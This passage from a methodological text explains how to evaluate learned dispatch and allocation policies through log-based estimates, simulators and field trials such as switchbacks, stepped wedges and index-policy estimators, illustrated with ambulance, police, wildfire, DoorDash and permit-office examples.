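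Uber keeps its real results confidential, so the published evidence comes from a simulated market with 100,000 customers. A faster dispatch method reduced late deliveries by about 4 percentage points, which raised customer value by 5.8% in a long simulated experiment. The effect took about three months to develop fully. Chronos predicted a 5.3% increase using only earlier records and a 56-day window, while a simple comparison of late and punctual orders gave an estimate of 61%.

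The result depended heavily on how the researchers estimated the chance of lateness. When they used a neural network trained to predict lateness accurately, the estimate was 17%, about three times too high. In the successful version, they chose weights so that late and punctual orders had the same average features. The simulator also made lateness random among orders with the same recorded features, which nobody can guarantee for real deliveries.

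An agency cannot use an estimate of this kind to decide whether to adopt a very different policy. In the permit records, moving 100 extensions from full review to the fast track would add about one defect. If the office applied that rate to all 4,500 reviewed buildings, it would expect 45 more defects, but moving them all would add 165 because most are large buildings. A straight-line estimate can stay accurate over a wider range, and in another of the Uber simulations it worked for a cut in late deliveries of about 8 points, but records from present practice do not show where it will fail.

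An agency could move towards a better policy in small steps, re-estimating after each one. A dispatch service could take a step every few months, but the permit office would have to wait ten years for the results of each. The Uber method also leaves out how serving one customer affects the service others receive, so a dispatch service would have to measure that separately.

### A checklist for the evaluator

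1. **Known propensities.** Check that the log contains them. If staff made the choices, estimate the probabilities in more than one way and see whether the answer changes. As a test, the method should also reproduce the known results of the old policy.
2. **Overlap.** List the kinds of case in which the old policy rarely or never took the new policy's action. Report the effective sample size and the largest weights, and check that the weights average about 1. If the evaluation leaves some cases out, say which.
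3. **Interval method.** Resample whole cases, or whole days if cases on the same day affect each other, and use a method suited to learning systems if one produced the records. Lee and colleagues warn that a carelessly computed interval can make every candidate policy look significantly better when none is.
4. **Sensitivity to hidden confounding.** Work out how strong an unrecorded difference would have to be to reverse the conclusion. If examiners had chosen the tracks in the permit records, they might have reviewed the 500 extensions that worried them. The estimate assumes that 2% of these would develop defects on the fast track. If the true figure were 9%, the new policy's advantage of 35 defects would disappear.
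5. **A result that should stop the exercise.** Run the same method on a policy that everyone knows to be dangerous, such as sending no ambulance to cardiac arrests. If that policy scores better than present practice, discard the estimate for the new policy as well, however narrow its interval.

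## Testing a policy in simulation

An evaluator can learn little from past records about a dispatch policy that is very different from the old one, because too few of the recorded days match it. A *simulator*, which is a computer model of the service, avoids this problem. It generates calls, sends ambulances according to the policy and calculates when they arrive. The evaluator can test any policy this way, including one too risky to try on patients, and can simulate a year of results without waiting a year for them.

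Learning systems also need far more experience than a real service could provide. Repasky, Wang and Xie (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch*, trained a patrol policy on up to 50 million simulated moves by individual police cars. Three real cars making one move a minute would take about 30 years to make that many. A field trial would also expose the public to the system's early mistakes. For these reasons, much of the research on learned dispatch has only simulated results.

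### The parts of a dispatch simulator

De Santis, Iannazzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment*, built a detailed simulator for Rieti, a mountainous Italian province with about 150,000 people and 13 ambulances. Each simulated call goes through these steps:

1. The simulator draws the time and place of the call from patterns in the 2023 records.
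2. A dispatch rule picks an ambulance, normally the nearest one available. To test a new policy, the evaluator would replace this rule.
3. The crew gets ready and drives to the patient.
4. The crew treats the patient and, if necessary, drives to the nearest suitable hospital.
5. The crew waits until the hospital takes over the patient, cleans the ambulance if necessary and becomes available again.

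Driving times come from routing software, multiplied by a correction factor $\alpha$. For each kind of trip, the researchers chose the factor that brought the software's time closest to the recorded times:

$$\alpha = \arg\min_{\alpha>0} \sum_{s} \left|\alpha\, T_{\text{software}} - T_{\text{recorded}}(s)\right|$$

Many ambulance simulators omit some of the steps in a call. De Santis and colleagues cite a review in which 78% of studies left out the crew's preparation time and 47% left out the time spent at the hospital. Simulated ambulances then arrive or become available too soon, which makes the service look better than it is.

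Even a complete simulator combines facts with assumptions:

| Part | What records can check | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | Number, time and place of past calls | Future demand will be similar |
| Travel times | Trips that ambulances have made | Times on routes that only the new policy would use |
| Time on scene and at hospital | Recorded length of each stage | These times will not change when different crews take the calls |
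| Staff behaviour | How often dispatchers overruled earlier advice | How often they will overrule the new policy |
| Outcome model | Survival after past calls, if the city has linked its hospital records | How the same patients would have fared with another ambulance |

Staff behaviour is hard to simulate. The Rieti simulator leaves out shift changes and never diverts an ambulance to a more urgent call, although *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* notes that dispatchers can redirect an ambulance already on its way. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (2026), a study of factories, identifies related problems when a policy moves from simulation to real use. The system may act on out-of-date information or choose an action that is not allowed, and it is then hard to tell whether the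 policy or its execution caused a bad result.

The Rieti simulator has no outcome model, since it measures only how quickly ambulances arrive. A designer could add one, but only by assuming how survival depends on response time and crew skill, which remains uncertain for many kinds of emergency. The permit office could likewise simulate how a policy changes the examiners' backlog and check the forecast within months. But to simulate defects, it would need to assume the defect rate of fast-tracked buildings, which is what it wants to find out.

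### Police patrols in Atlanta

Repasky and colleagues trained a system to decide both where police cars patrol and which car answers each call. They modelled three police beats in southwest Atlanta as a network of 154 places, with one car per beat. About 90,000 calls from 2009 to early 2012 determined where simulated incidents occurred.

They compared five policies over 100 runs of 5,000 simulated minutes each. The first imitates real patrols, using two days of data on the movements of Atlanta police cars. The policies without learned dispatch send the closest free car to waiting calls in order of arrival.

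| Policy | Mean response (minutes) | 95% of responses within (minutes) | Calls lost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real patrols | 11.7 | 22 | 110 |
| Random patrols | 11.4 | 21 | 104 |
| Learned patrols only | 11.3 | 21 | 107 |
| Learned dispatch only | 9.50 | 22 | 99 |
| Both learned | 9.39 | 22 | 92 |

Responses were 20% faster on average under the fully learned policy than under the imitation of real patrols. Nearly all of the gain came from dispatch, and the slowest responses did not improve. Some calls are lost because of an artificial rule in the simulator. When the queue is full, a new call replaces the one that has waited longest. The replaced call never receives a response, so the response times exclude it.

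The simulated workload is also doubtful. The records average about one call every 18 minutes, but the simulator generates one every four minutes and assumes officers spend an average of five minutes at the scene. Repasky and colleagues set both figures as constants and report no comparison between simulated and recorded response times. Their results show that the method can find a better policy for this simulated district, but are weak evidence of how much faster Atlanta's police could respond.

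### Ambulance studies since 2025

More recent work on ambulances has compared learned policies with stronger alternatives. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) tested policies that choose both which ambulance to send and where it should wait afterwards. With 25 ambulances and high demand, the best learned policy cut the mean response time by 7.3% compared with a benchmark that used fixed waiting positions, but by only 2.5% compared with one that changed the positions as conditions changed. A city that already repositions its idle ambulances should expect a gain closer to 2.5%.

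For *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026), Lin, Long and Nguyen worked with the Hong Kong Fire Services Department, which supplied ten years of cardiac arrest records. Their system learns travel times from them and sends a second ambulance only if it might arrive much earlier than the first. It addresses the same dispatch problem without using reinforcement learning. In replays of past incidents, it achieved shorter travel times than the comparison rules while sending a similar number of ambulances.

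One of the researchers' examples shows why a single travel forecast can be misleading. Google predicted a 712-second trip from one depot and an 802-second trip from another. The researchers then simulated both trips, requesting a new forecast after each stretch of road. The times became 932 and 792 seconds, so the first depot went from 90 seconds faster to 140 seconds slower. The revised times were also based on Google's forecasts, not on actual ambulance trips.

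The closest example of a policy moving from simulation into public service is still Tennessee's motorway speed-limit system, which trained in a traffic simulator before it set limits on real roads.

### Wildfires too rare to score decisions

In wildfire prevention, the simulator may have to supply the reward as well. Suppose an agency clears brush from 20 hillsides, each with a 1% chance of fire a year (the figures are invented). It can expect only one fire on this land in five years, which is far too little evidence to learn which hillsides to clear. A model can score each decision immediately. If clearing a hillside would reduce the damage from a fire from 40 houses to 10, the reward is

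$$0.01 \times (40 - 10) = 0.3 \text{ houses saved per year}$$

The system then learns to reduce the risk in the model. Whether it also reduces the real risk depends on how accurate the 1% and both damage figures are.

Henderson and colleagues take the simulation in their wildfire example from a study by Lauer and co-authors, and describe the study as a way to learn forest management that reduces wildfire risk. However, *A review of machine learning applications in wildfire science and management* (2020) reports that the study aimed to maximise wealth from timber in a fire-prone part of Oregon. The two aims overlap because fire destroys timber, but a reward based on timber gives no credit for protecting a town. Henderson and colleagues consider federal records of real fires on treated land to be limited, and leave open how to use those records to evaluate a policy without fitting the policy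 to the peculiarities of a few fires.

Newer simulators are faster and use more data. Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *JaxWildfire*, simulate fire spreading by chance between the squares of a grid, in software that runs 6 to 35 times faster than existing simulators. *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* (2026) used more than 9.5 million real data samples to predict where fires start, then trained a system to fight them by helicopter in a simulator with real terrain and weather. Using realistic terrain does not show whether a helicopter would slow a real fire as much as a simulated one.

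### How a policy exploits the simulator's errors

A learning system searches for the policy that scores best in the simulator, so it may exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose a bridge takes 4 minutes to cross in the simulator but 12 minutes in reality. Dispatchers know the bridge is slow and use it for only 1% of trips. The simulator's average response time under the old policy is therefore too low by only 0.08 minutes, or about five seconds, and the simulator appears to fit the records very well.

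The learned policy treats the bridge as a shortcut and uses it for 20% of trips. If the simulator predicts that this policy will save one minute per trip, the prediction overstates the saving by

$$\sum_r \left[p_{\text{new}}(r) - p_{\text{old}}(r)\right] e_r = (0.20 - 0.01) \times 8 = 1.52 \text{ minutes}$$

where $p(r)$ is the share of trips that use route $r$ and $e_r$ is the real travel time minus the simulated one. The new policy would actually be about half a minute slower than the old one. The formula also shows when an error is harmless. If every route takes two minutes longer than the simulator assumes, the errors cancel and the predicted saving is still right, apart from any effect of keeping ambulances busy for longer.

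Searching through many policies makes the problem worse. If 100 policies are equally good and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the one that looks best will appear about 2.5 points better than it is. Running the simulator for longer does not help, because the error is in the model.

*Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) illustrates how a wrong model can lead to dangerous decisions. Electricity companies sometimes switch off power lines to prevent wildfires. The study compared planning methods that used a simplified, linear risk model with a reinforcement learning system trained on a model in which the risk jumps at a threshold. Under extreme fire danger, the methods using the linear model left some lines carrying amounts of power that were highly dangerous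 under the threshold model. The learned system reduced those flows to almost nothing by disconnecting some customers. But the researchers treated the threshold model as the truth and also trained the system on it, which gave the system an advantage it would not have on real power lines.

### Validating the simulator

An evaluator can test a simulator in four steps, each more demanding than the last:

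1. Reproduce the service's past results under the old policy.
2. Predict the results of a period whose records the modellers did not use.
3. Predict the effect of a real past change in practice, using only data from before the change.
4. Vary the uncertain assumptions and check whether the policies keep the same ranking.

De Santis and colleagues carried out the first step in detail for Rieti, comparing the simulator with the records on the number of calls, the workload of each base and the response times. Ambulances reached 61.6% of urgent calls within 20 minutes in the records and 66.7% in the simulator. The figures for 30 minutes were much closer, at 86.4% and 86.0%. The researchers consider errors of this size normal for such models.

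The error is large compared with most of the gains they then simulated. Of the eight changes to the fleet they tried, only adding a round-the-clock ambulance at Rieti's fire station changed the 20-minute figure for urgent calls by more than the simulator's error of 5.1 percentage points. It raised the figure by 7.6 points. Moving an existing ambulance there raised it by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 2.3. That narrow interval reflects only chance differences between 30 simulated years. The 2-point gain could still be right if the simulator's error is similar before and after the move, but the first step cannot establish this.

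The 2023 records supplied both the simulator's inputs and the results it had to match, so the second step would require records from another year. That step might also reveal problems with the data. The researchers began with 18,611 recorded missions but simulated only about 12,100 calls a year after cleaning the records. If some of the missing missions kept the same ambulances busy, the simulated ambulances are available too often, which could explain part of the error.

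The third step is the most informative because it tests a predicted difference between two ways of working. If the simulator predicts that a new ambulance station would raise coverage by 4 points and the records show a rise of 1 point (invented figures), the evaluator should distrust the simulator's forecast for a learned policy too. The evaluator must allow for anything else that changed that year. An accurate prediction is still limited evidence if the learned policy differs from past practice much more than the new station did.

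The police study shows why the fourth step matters. Repasky and colleagues also trained policies for an invented district with either many calls or few. With many calls, learned dispatch combined with random patrols lost 78 calls per run, versus 131 under the simple rules. With few calls, the same combination lost 54, versus 7 under the simple rules, and was slightly slower on average. Someone who tested only the high call volume would have recommended a policy that did much worse when calls were few.

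For a dispatch policy, the evaluator should vary at least the travel times on rarely used routes, the time crews spend at hospital and the share of recommendations that dispatchers overrule. Testing the policy in a simulator that a different team built also helps, because the policy was not trained on that simulator's errors.

### What a simulated gain supports

A gain in simulation is evidence that the new policy would do better if the service worked as the simulator assumes. Simulation results can be enough to reject a policy. If a learned policy cannot beat the nearest-ambulance rule even in the simulator where it was trained, a field trial is hard to justify. For the policies that remain, simulation can help the service choose which to try first and estimate how many calls a trial would need.

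*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to compare versions of a learning system before a nine-month trial, scheduled to begin in autumn 2026. The system will decide twice a day whether to send people a suggestion to exercise. The reward is a weekly survey of how participants feel about physical activity, so up to 12 decisions share one result. The simulator includes missing surveys and differences between participants, and the researchers calibrated it with data from an earlier trial. That trial repeatedly randomised the same kind of decision, so its data provide better evidence about the effects of each action than an ambulance service could get from ordinary records.

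Sometimes a trial is impossible. A city cannot arrange earthquakes to compare dispatch policies, or build ambulance stations at ten sites to find the best one. It must still decide, and without a simulator its decision also depends on assumptions about demand and travel times, which usually nobody writes down. In Rieti, the ambulance bases had ended up wherever public buildings were available. Even a rough simulator may improve on that, and people can examine and criticize its assumptions.

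Henderson and colleagues doubt that existing simulations of public policy problems are accurate enough to train systems for real use. Their doubt applies most strongly to simulations of how people will behave, and less to simulations of driving times between stations. A service that has to rely on simulation alone should choose a policy that does reasonably well under every plausible set of assumptions, rather than one that does best under a single set.

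## Running a field trial

Past records and simulations can show that a policy deserves a trial, but an agency learns how it works in practice only by using it on real cases. In a field trial, chance decides which cases get the new policy and which get existing practice, so the two groups start out alike apart from luck. The evaluator can randomise persons, whole districts, blocks of time, or the date on which each district starts. The choice depends on how far the effects of a decision spread and how long they take to appear. (The dispatch, permit and telephone figures below are invented unless they come from a named source.)

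### Persons or districts

Randomising individual people usually gives the most precise estimate for a given number of cases. It also suits late outcomes such as building defects, because each case stays in its group however long the evaluator follows it.

Even this design can need many cases. If a new dispatch policy saves four more patients per 1,000, a trial that randomises individual calls needs about 107,000 calls to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. At 200 calls a day, that takes nearly 18 months.

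Randomising individuals gives misleading results when one person's treatment affects another's outcome (interference), as when two patients need the same ambulance. In the earlier example of two calls a few minutes apart, the waits were 6 and 14 minutes if the nearest ambulance went to the first patient, and 8 and 7 if the dispatcher held it back. Suppose existing practice sends the nearest ambulance, the new policy holds it back, and the city tosses a coin for each call. First callers wait 8 minutes under the new policy and 6 under the old one. Second callers wait 7 or 14 minutes depending on which policy the first caller got, so they average 10.5 minutes under both. In the trial, the average wait is therefore 9.25 minutes under the new policy and 8.25 under the old one. But if the city used one policy for everyone, the average would be 7.5 minutes under the new policy and 10 under the old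 one.

Participants can also compete for staff. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (2024) finds that recruiting more people without adding staff can make a trial less likely to detect an effect. Suppose a team of nurses visits 300 patients promptly and raises their recovery rate by 10 points from about 50%, with a standard error of 4 points. If the evaluator doubles the treatment and control groups but keeps the same team, patients wait longer, and the gain might fall to 5 points with a standard error of 3, which is weaker evidence of an effect. For the same reason, a service that expands the programme after the trial without hiring more nurses could get a smaller gain than the trial measured.

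Randomising whole districts keeps most interference inside one group, provided that ambulances rarely cross the boundaries. A district can also stay on one policy for years, so slow effects have time to appear. The main disadvantage is a loss of precision, because patients in the same district tend to have similar results. With $n$ patients in districts of $m$ each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between patients in the same district, the trial is worth about

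$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent patients. For 20 districts of 500 patients and a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 patients are worth about 1,670.

### Alternating between policies

In a *switchback* trial, the whole city uses one policy at a time, and the evaluators randomly choose the policy for each block of time. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) explains that ride-hailing companies test this way because a new fare for some drivers changes what the other drivers do. An ambulance service could do the same, with every crew on duty following the same policy.

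According to *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026), the number of observations alone is a poor guide to a switchback's chance of detecting an effect. Two weeks of 12-hour blocks, for example, would include 2,800 calls but only 28 random assignments.

Each block also affects the next. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, give the example of a platform that compares sending the nearest worker with a policy that saves well-placed workers for later jobs. Each policy starts with workers where the other left them, so the nearest-worker rule starts with unusually well-placed workers and the other policy starts with badly placed ones. This *carryover* makes the two policies look more alike than they are.

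Suppose response times would average 8 minutes if the city always used the new policy and 10 if it always used the old one. After each switch, the average moves steadily from one level to the other over two hours. If the city alternates every four hours, blocks under the new policy average 8.5 minutes and blocks under the old one 9.5. The measured difference is one minute, half the true difference. Leaving out the first two hours of each block, known as a *burn-in period*, gives the correct difference of two minutes but discards half the data.

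Hu and Wager prove that the error of a standard switchback, without burn-in, shrinks no faster than the cube root of its length, so halving the error can require a trial eight times as long. A suitable burn-in reduces this to slightly more than four times. Their proof assumes that the influence of past decisions fades exponentially, which excludes effects that persist or build up. Bojinov and colleagues assume instead that carryover stops completely after a fixed time, such as the one or two hours they cite for temporary price rises in ride-hailing. A switchback's estimate also applies only to conditions like those during the trial, so a trial in December provides little evidence about July.

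A late outcome doesn't by itself rule out a switchback. A patient who calls on Tuesday belongs to Tuesday's policy, even if the city learns a month later whether the patient survived. The difficulty arises when a policy affects *other* cases after the next switch. Let $W_t$ be 1 if the new policy runs on day $t$ and 0 otherwise, and suppose that survival among that day's callers is

$$Y_t = a + \tau_0 W_t + \tau_7 W_{t-7} + \varepsilon_t$$

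where $a$ is survival under the old policy, $\tau_0$ is the immediate effect, $\tau_7$ is an effect a week later and $\varepsilon_t$ is chance variation. Suppose the new policy immediately saves 2 more patients per 1,000, but tires the crews so much that 3 more per 1,000 die a week later. Used all the time, it would cost one life per 1,000. If a daily coin toss sets the policy, the tired crews are equally common on new-policy and old-policy days. The later deaths cancel out of the comparison, and the trial reports a gain of 2. Strict daily alternation is even worse. Each old-policy day then comes seven days after a new-policy day and gets the blame for the deaths, so the trial reports a gain of 5.

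Running the trial for longer would not correct either result, because the blocks themselves would have to last much longer than a week. Only six or seven eight-week blocks fit in a year. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carryover and high switching costs among the conditions that may make a switchback unsuitable. In a control room, switching costs would include confusion among dispatchers whose instructions keep changing.

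### A switchback at DoorDash

The delivery company DoorDash has tested a reinforcement learning system for dispatch in this way. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes the system. The company's existing software still chooses the courier, and the system only adjusts how much weight that software gives to speed, as opposed to having one courier carry several orders. About every 20 seconds, it picks one of five settings for each store, from 20% below the usual weight to 20% above.

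The system learns from two signals that arrive after the delivery: the time from order to drop-off, and how much longer the courier was busy than a direct trip would have taken. The reward averages both over a region because a choice for one store affects couriers nearby. To collect training data, the company randomly picked 0.5% of its regions every two hours. It tried settings entirely at random for about two days, then used an early version of the policy half the time for another two days.

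The trial covered about 4,000 regions for two weeks. Every two hours, about half of the regions were randomly assigned to the learned policy and the rest to the usual fixed weight.

| Measure | Fixed weight | Estimated change under the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Courier's time per delivery | 1,163 seconds | −1.3 seconds |
| Courier's wait for the order | 277 seconds | −0.9 seconds |
| Orders that share a courier's trip | 47.5% | +0.5 percentage points |
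| Time from order to delivery | 1,956 seconds | +1.0 second, not significant |
| Orders over 20 minutes late | 2.09% | −0.01 percentage points, not significant |

The gains are small, but the trial was large enough to detect them. The trial also supports the claim that customers did not suffer noticeably, since the reported p-value implies that any slowdown was probably below three seconds. Slightly fewer orders were very late at dinner time, but that result is less convincing because it only just reached significance and was one of ten comparisons.

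Carryover could have distorted these figures. An average delivery takes 33 minutes, so roughly a quarter of orders would finish after the two-hour block in which the customer placed them. Wu, Hou and Xie monitored carryover but report no figures for it. Couriers working near a boundary may also have linked regions using different policies.

A city ambulance service would have much less data. In two weeks, DoorDash randomly assigned a region to a policy for two hours about 670,000 times, whereas a city with a single fleet would do so 168 times. The experiment is good evidence that a service can test a learned dispatch policy safely when it limits what the policy can change. However, DoorDash's main outcome arrives within the hour, so the experiment does not show how to handle outcomes that take weeks.

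### Starting districts at random dates

In a *stepped wedge*, every district starts with existing practice, and all of them eventually switch to the new policy, in random order. Managers may accept this more readily than a trial that leaves some districts out, especially if they could not launch everywhere at once anyway. Interference matters as much as in any other trial of districts.

The design makes it hard to measure effects that take time. Only the first districts to start reach the longest duration of use, and they reach it at the end of the trial, when no district is still under the old policy. Halkiewicz and Alexeev (2026), in *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects*, prove that data from this final period can show only how the effect differs between early and late starters, not how large it is.

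Late outcomes add to the problem. *Surrogate-Assisted Estimation of Exposure-Time Effects in Stepped-Wedge Trials with Administratively Censored Outcomes* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic data based on the design of a Washington State trial, in which health districts introduced a programme to treat the partners of patients with sexually transmitted infections. The synthetic data include an added outcome that takes 12 months to appear. At the time of the analysis, 85% of the records from the last group of districts to start had no outcome yet.

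An evaluator can make matters worse by assuming that the full effect appears at once. Li and colleagues calculate that, with seven periods and equal groups, such an analysis gives 46% of the weight to the first period of use and 4% to the fifth. If a policy adds 1 point to survival in its first quarter, 2 in its second and so on up to 5, the estimate is about 2 points, although the average effect is 3. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) warns that this assumption can be severely misleading. Halkiewicz and Alexeev recount that the estimate can even have the wrong sign in some analyses.

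Estimating a separate effect for each length of use avoids the assumption but makes the result less precise. In an example with 24 groups and five periods, Halkiewicz and Alexeev find that it multiplies the variance by 2.27. Keeping four of the groups on a waiting list until the trial ends reduces the multiplier to 1.52. An evaluator should not be reassured if a test finds no sign of a changing effect. In a tuberculosis trial that they reanalysed, the test had only a 37% chance of detecting a change big enough to make the usual 95% interval wrong about half the time.

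Li and colleagues suggest assigning more districts to the last group, since only those districts provide a comparison for the longest use. In their simulation, this roughly halved the variance of the estimated effect at that length of use. They also predict missing outcomes from an early measure, with a separate prediction for each length of use, which requires some late outcomes for every length.

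| What chance assigns | Dispatch case | Permit case |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Misleading, because calls share ambulances | The best choice if the trial does not change examiners' workload much |
| Districts | Suitable for a region with many separate ambulance fleets | Suitable if many cities take part |
| Time blocks | The best choice for one city, if carryover fades within hours | Little advantage, because one block's backlog runs into the next |
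| Start dates | Suitable for a regional launch that keeps a waiting list | Possible, but someone must still follow the buildings until 2041 |

### When the service can help only a few

Suppose a health service has 20,000 patients and enough staff to call 300 of them. About half the patients keep their next appointment, and a call raises a patient's chance of doing so by 10 percentage points. The service uses an *index policy*, which scores each person and gives the scarce resource to those with the highest scores. The evaluator randomly assigns 10,000 patients to a policy arm, where the 300 with the highest scores get a call, and 10,000 to a control arm, where nobody does.

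The obvious comparison is between the two arms. Only 3% of the policy arm received a call, so the expected difference and its standard error are

$$0.03 \times 10 = 0.3 \text{ points}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

The calls lead to 30 more kept appointments, but chance alone commonly shifts the difference between the arms by 70. The 9,700 patients in the policy arm who got no call add only noise to that difference.

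Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) adapt a *subgroup estimator* that leaves them out:

1. Score everyone in both arms with the same index.
2. Take the 300 patients whom the policy picked in the policy arm.
3. Take the 300 whom it would have picked in the control arm.
4. Subtract the second group's success rate from the first group's.

The expected result is now 10 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/300}$, or about 4 points, so the evaluator can be reasonably confident that the calls help. To reach the same confidence by comparing whole arms, the service would need about 333,000 patients in each arm and 10,000 calls.

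The method assumes that the participants are independent draws from one population and that a call to one does not affect another. Everyone the policy picks must also get the call, and the service must keep the same records in both arms so that it can calculate the scores. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the confidence intervals are valid in large trials with a single round of choices, but they rely on simulations for trials with several rounds.

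In simulated trials with 5,000 people per arm and calls for a fifth of them, the subgroup estimator's intervals were usually about a third as wide as those from comparing whole arms. When the resource was extremely scarce, the whole-arm intervals were up to eight times as wide. The subgroup estimator's intervals contained the true value 93.5% to 94.7% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Boehmer and colleagues also constructed a case in which comparing whole arms works better. In that case, people near the cut-off have much higher outcomes than everyone else, so small differences in who falls above it matter a great deal.

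Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, had already reduced the noise in another way, which also works when both arms use a policy. Take two patients in different arms who both went without a call, and who would also have gone without one if they had changed places. Swapping them produces another trial that could just as easily have happened, and its results are already known. The method averages over all such swaps:

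1. Group together people who received the same treatment in every round, whichever arm they were in.
2. Find each policy's cut-off in each round, meaning the lowest score that received the resource.
3. Mark a person as swappable if both policies put them on the same side of the cut-off in every round. Exclude anyone exactly at a cut-off.
4. Replace each swappable person's result with the average for swappable people in the same treatment group, then add up the results in each arm.

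In symbols, the estimated total for arm $j$ is

$$\hat{V}_j = \sum_{i \in \text{arm } j} \big(\Lambda_i\, \bar{r}_{g(i)} + (1-\Lambda_i)\, r_i\big)$$

where $r_i$ is person $i$'s result, $\Lambda_i$ is 1 if that person is swappable and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{r}_{g(i)}$ is the average for swappable people in the same treatment group. The method assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and that each score depends only on that person's own record. The participants need not be a random sample of any larger population.

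Mate and colleagues report that the method cut the error by up to about 70%. In simulations based on tuberculosis patients, matching it took the average of 2 to 9 ordinary trials when the two policies differed, and 13 in a test where both arms used the same policy. For a real trial of health calls in India, the method estimated that the calls had kept 815 people from dropping out, rather than the 622 estimated without it, though nobody knows the true number. Boehmer and colleagues consider their own method about equally precise for a single round of choices, and only theirs supplies confidence intervals.

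### The effect of the calls and the value of choosing well

The 10-point result shows that the calls helped the patients who got them, but not that the index chose those patients well. If calls help every patient equally, choosing 300 patients at random would work just as well. If a call raises attendance by 8 points for the average patient, using the index produces 30 extra kept appointments and random selection produces 24, so the index adds only six.

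The subgroup estimator can show whether the service should make the calls at all. To find out whether the service should use this index, the evaluator must compare the effect with that of a second arm, in which the service chooses people another way. If each effect comes from a separate trial with a standard error of 4 points, their difference has a standard error of nearly 6, so the index's advantage of 2 points per call would be far too small to detect. Mate and colleagues' method can compare two policy arms directly. It averages away chance differences among people whom both policies would treat alike, but cannot remove the noise from those whom they treat differently.

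The permit office has the same problem, since the new policy and the examiners would choose the same track for most applications. If the rate of serious defects under existing practice is 3%, a trial that randomises every application needs about 93 years of applications to have an 80% chance of detecting ten more defective buildings per 10,000, the most the council allows. Suppose the office instead records the policy's and the examiner's choices for every application and randomises only where they disagree, which is 10% of the time. The additional defects all fall in that tenth, where the rate rises from 3% to 4%. The office then needs about 10,600 disagreements, or 11 years of applications, so one city still cannot check the council's limit in a one-year trial.

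### How long to follow people, and losing some of them

Following people for longer captures more of the effect but also adds more noise from unrelated events in their lives. Boehmer and colleagues tested this in simulations where the true effect built up over ten steps. In the tuberculosis version, stopping after two steps made the interval less than a quarter as wide, but it lay below the true effect in all 1,000 trials. In the other two versions, stopping after six steps raised the lower limit for the effect compared with waiting for all ten.

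A short follow-up can therefore give a conservative lower bound on a policy's benefit if later effects only add to the early ones. The Jordanian cash grants fit that pattern, because their benefit appeared months later. A permit policy might not, because it could speed up decisions now but lead to defects that appear years later. The evaluator should continue the trial until the outcome named in the statement of success is due, and use earlier results only as warnings.

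Even a few missing patients can hide a small effect. Suppose the city finds hospital records for 95% of patients under the new dispatch policy, of whom 94.4% survived, and for 98% under the old one, of whom 94.0% survived. Depending on what happened to the rest, the true difference in survival could be from −4.4 to +2.6 percentage points. Narrower limits require assumptions about the missing patients, so it is much better to find them.

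Trials of index policies can lose people from only one arm. If staff discover that 30 of the policy arm's 300 telephone numbers no longer work, they may drop those patients from the results. Nobody calls the control arm, so its patients with bad numbers stay in. Suppose calls have no effect and patients with bad numbers keep 20% of their appointments. Dropping them raises the policy arm's rate from 50% to 53.3%, which makes the calls appear to work. The evaluator should keep all 300 patients and describe the result as the effect of trying to call them.

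### Registering the plan

Before the trial starts, the evaluator should publish a dated plan in a public registry. Besides the statement of success, the plan should include the unit of randomisation, the number of cases, the length of any burn-in, how the evaluator will handle missing outcomes, and the conditions for stopping early.

For an index policy, the office should also deposit the exact version of the scoring software, because the scores determine which people in the control arm serve as the comparison. If everyone in one arm received a call, the evaluator could use the subgroup estimator to assess any number of indices afterwards from that single trial, which is useful for research. But if calls helped nobody, the best of 20 unrelated indices, each picking 300 people, would still appear to add 7 or 8 points by luck, so an index chosen in this way needs a new trial.

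### Withholding a service

A trial is easiest to defend when the service cannot help everyone. The health service in the example makes 300 calls with or without a trial, but the trial changes who receives them. Without it, the service would call the 300 patients with the highest scores among all 20,000. The trial puts about 150 of those patients in the control arm, and their calls go to patients with lower scores. If the index finds the people who benefit most, some of those 150 are worse off because of the trial. The main argument for running it is that the service does not yet know whether the index finds those people.

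Some trial designs give everyone a chance of receiving a limited resource. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) studies services that randomise people's places in priority queues so that they can learn about the resource's effects while handing it out. A service could give the neediest people a better chance of a high place, as long as it records the probabilities and uses them in the analysis.

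An ambulance trial must still send an ambulance to everyone who needs one, so it compares two ways of sending them. It is acceptable only while there is genuine doubt about which is better. Callers cannot realistically give consent in an emergency, so the city should seek approval from an independent ethics committee and tell residents in advance. The city also needs to track early warning signs, such as very late arrivals and deaths before hospital, so that it can stop a harmful trial without waiting for the 30-day results.

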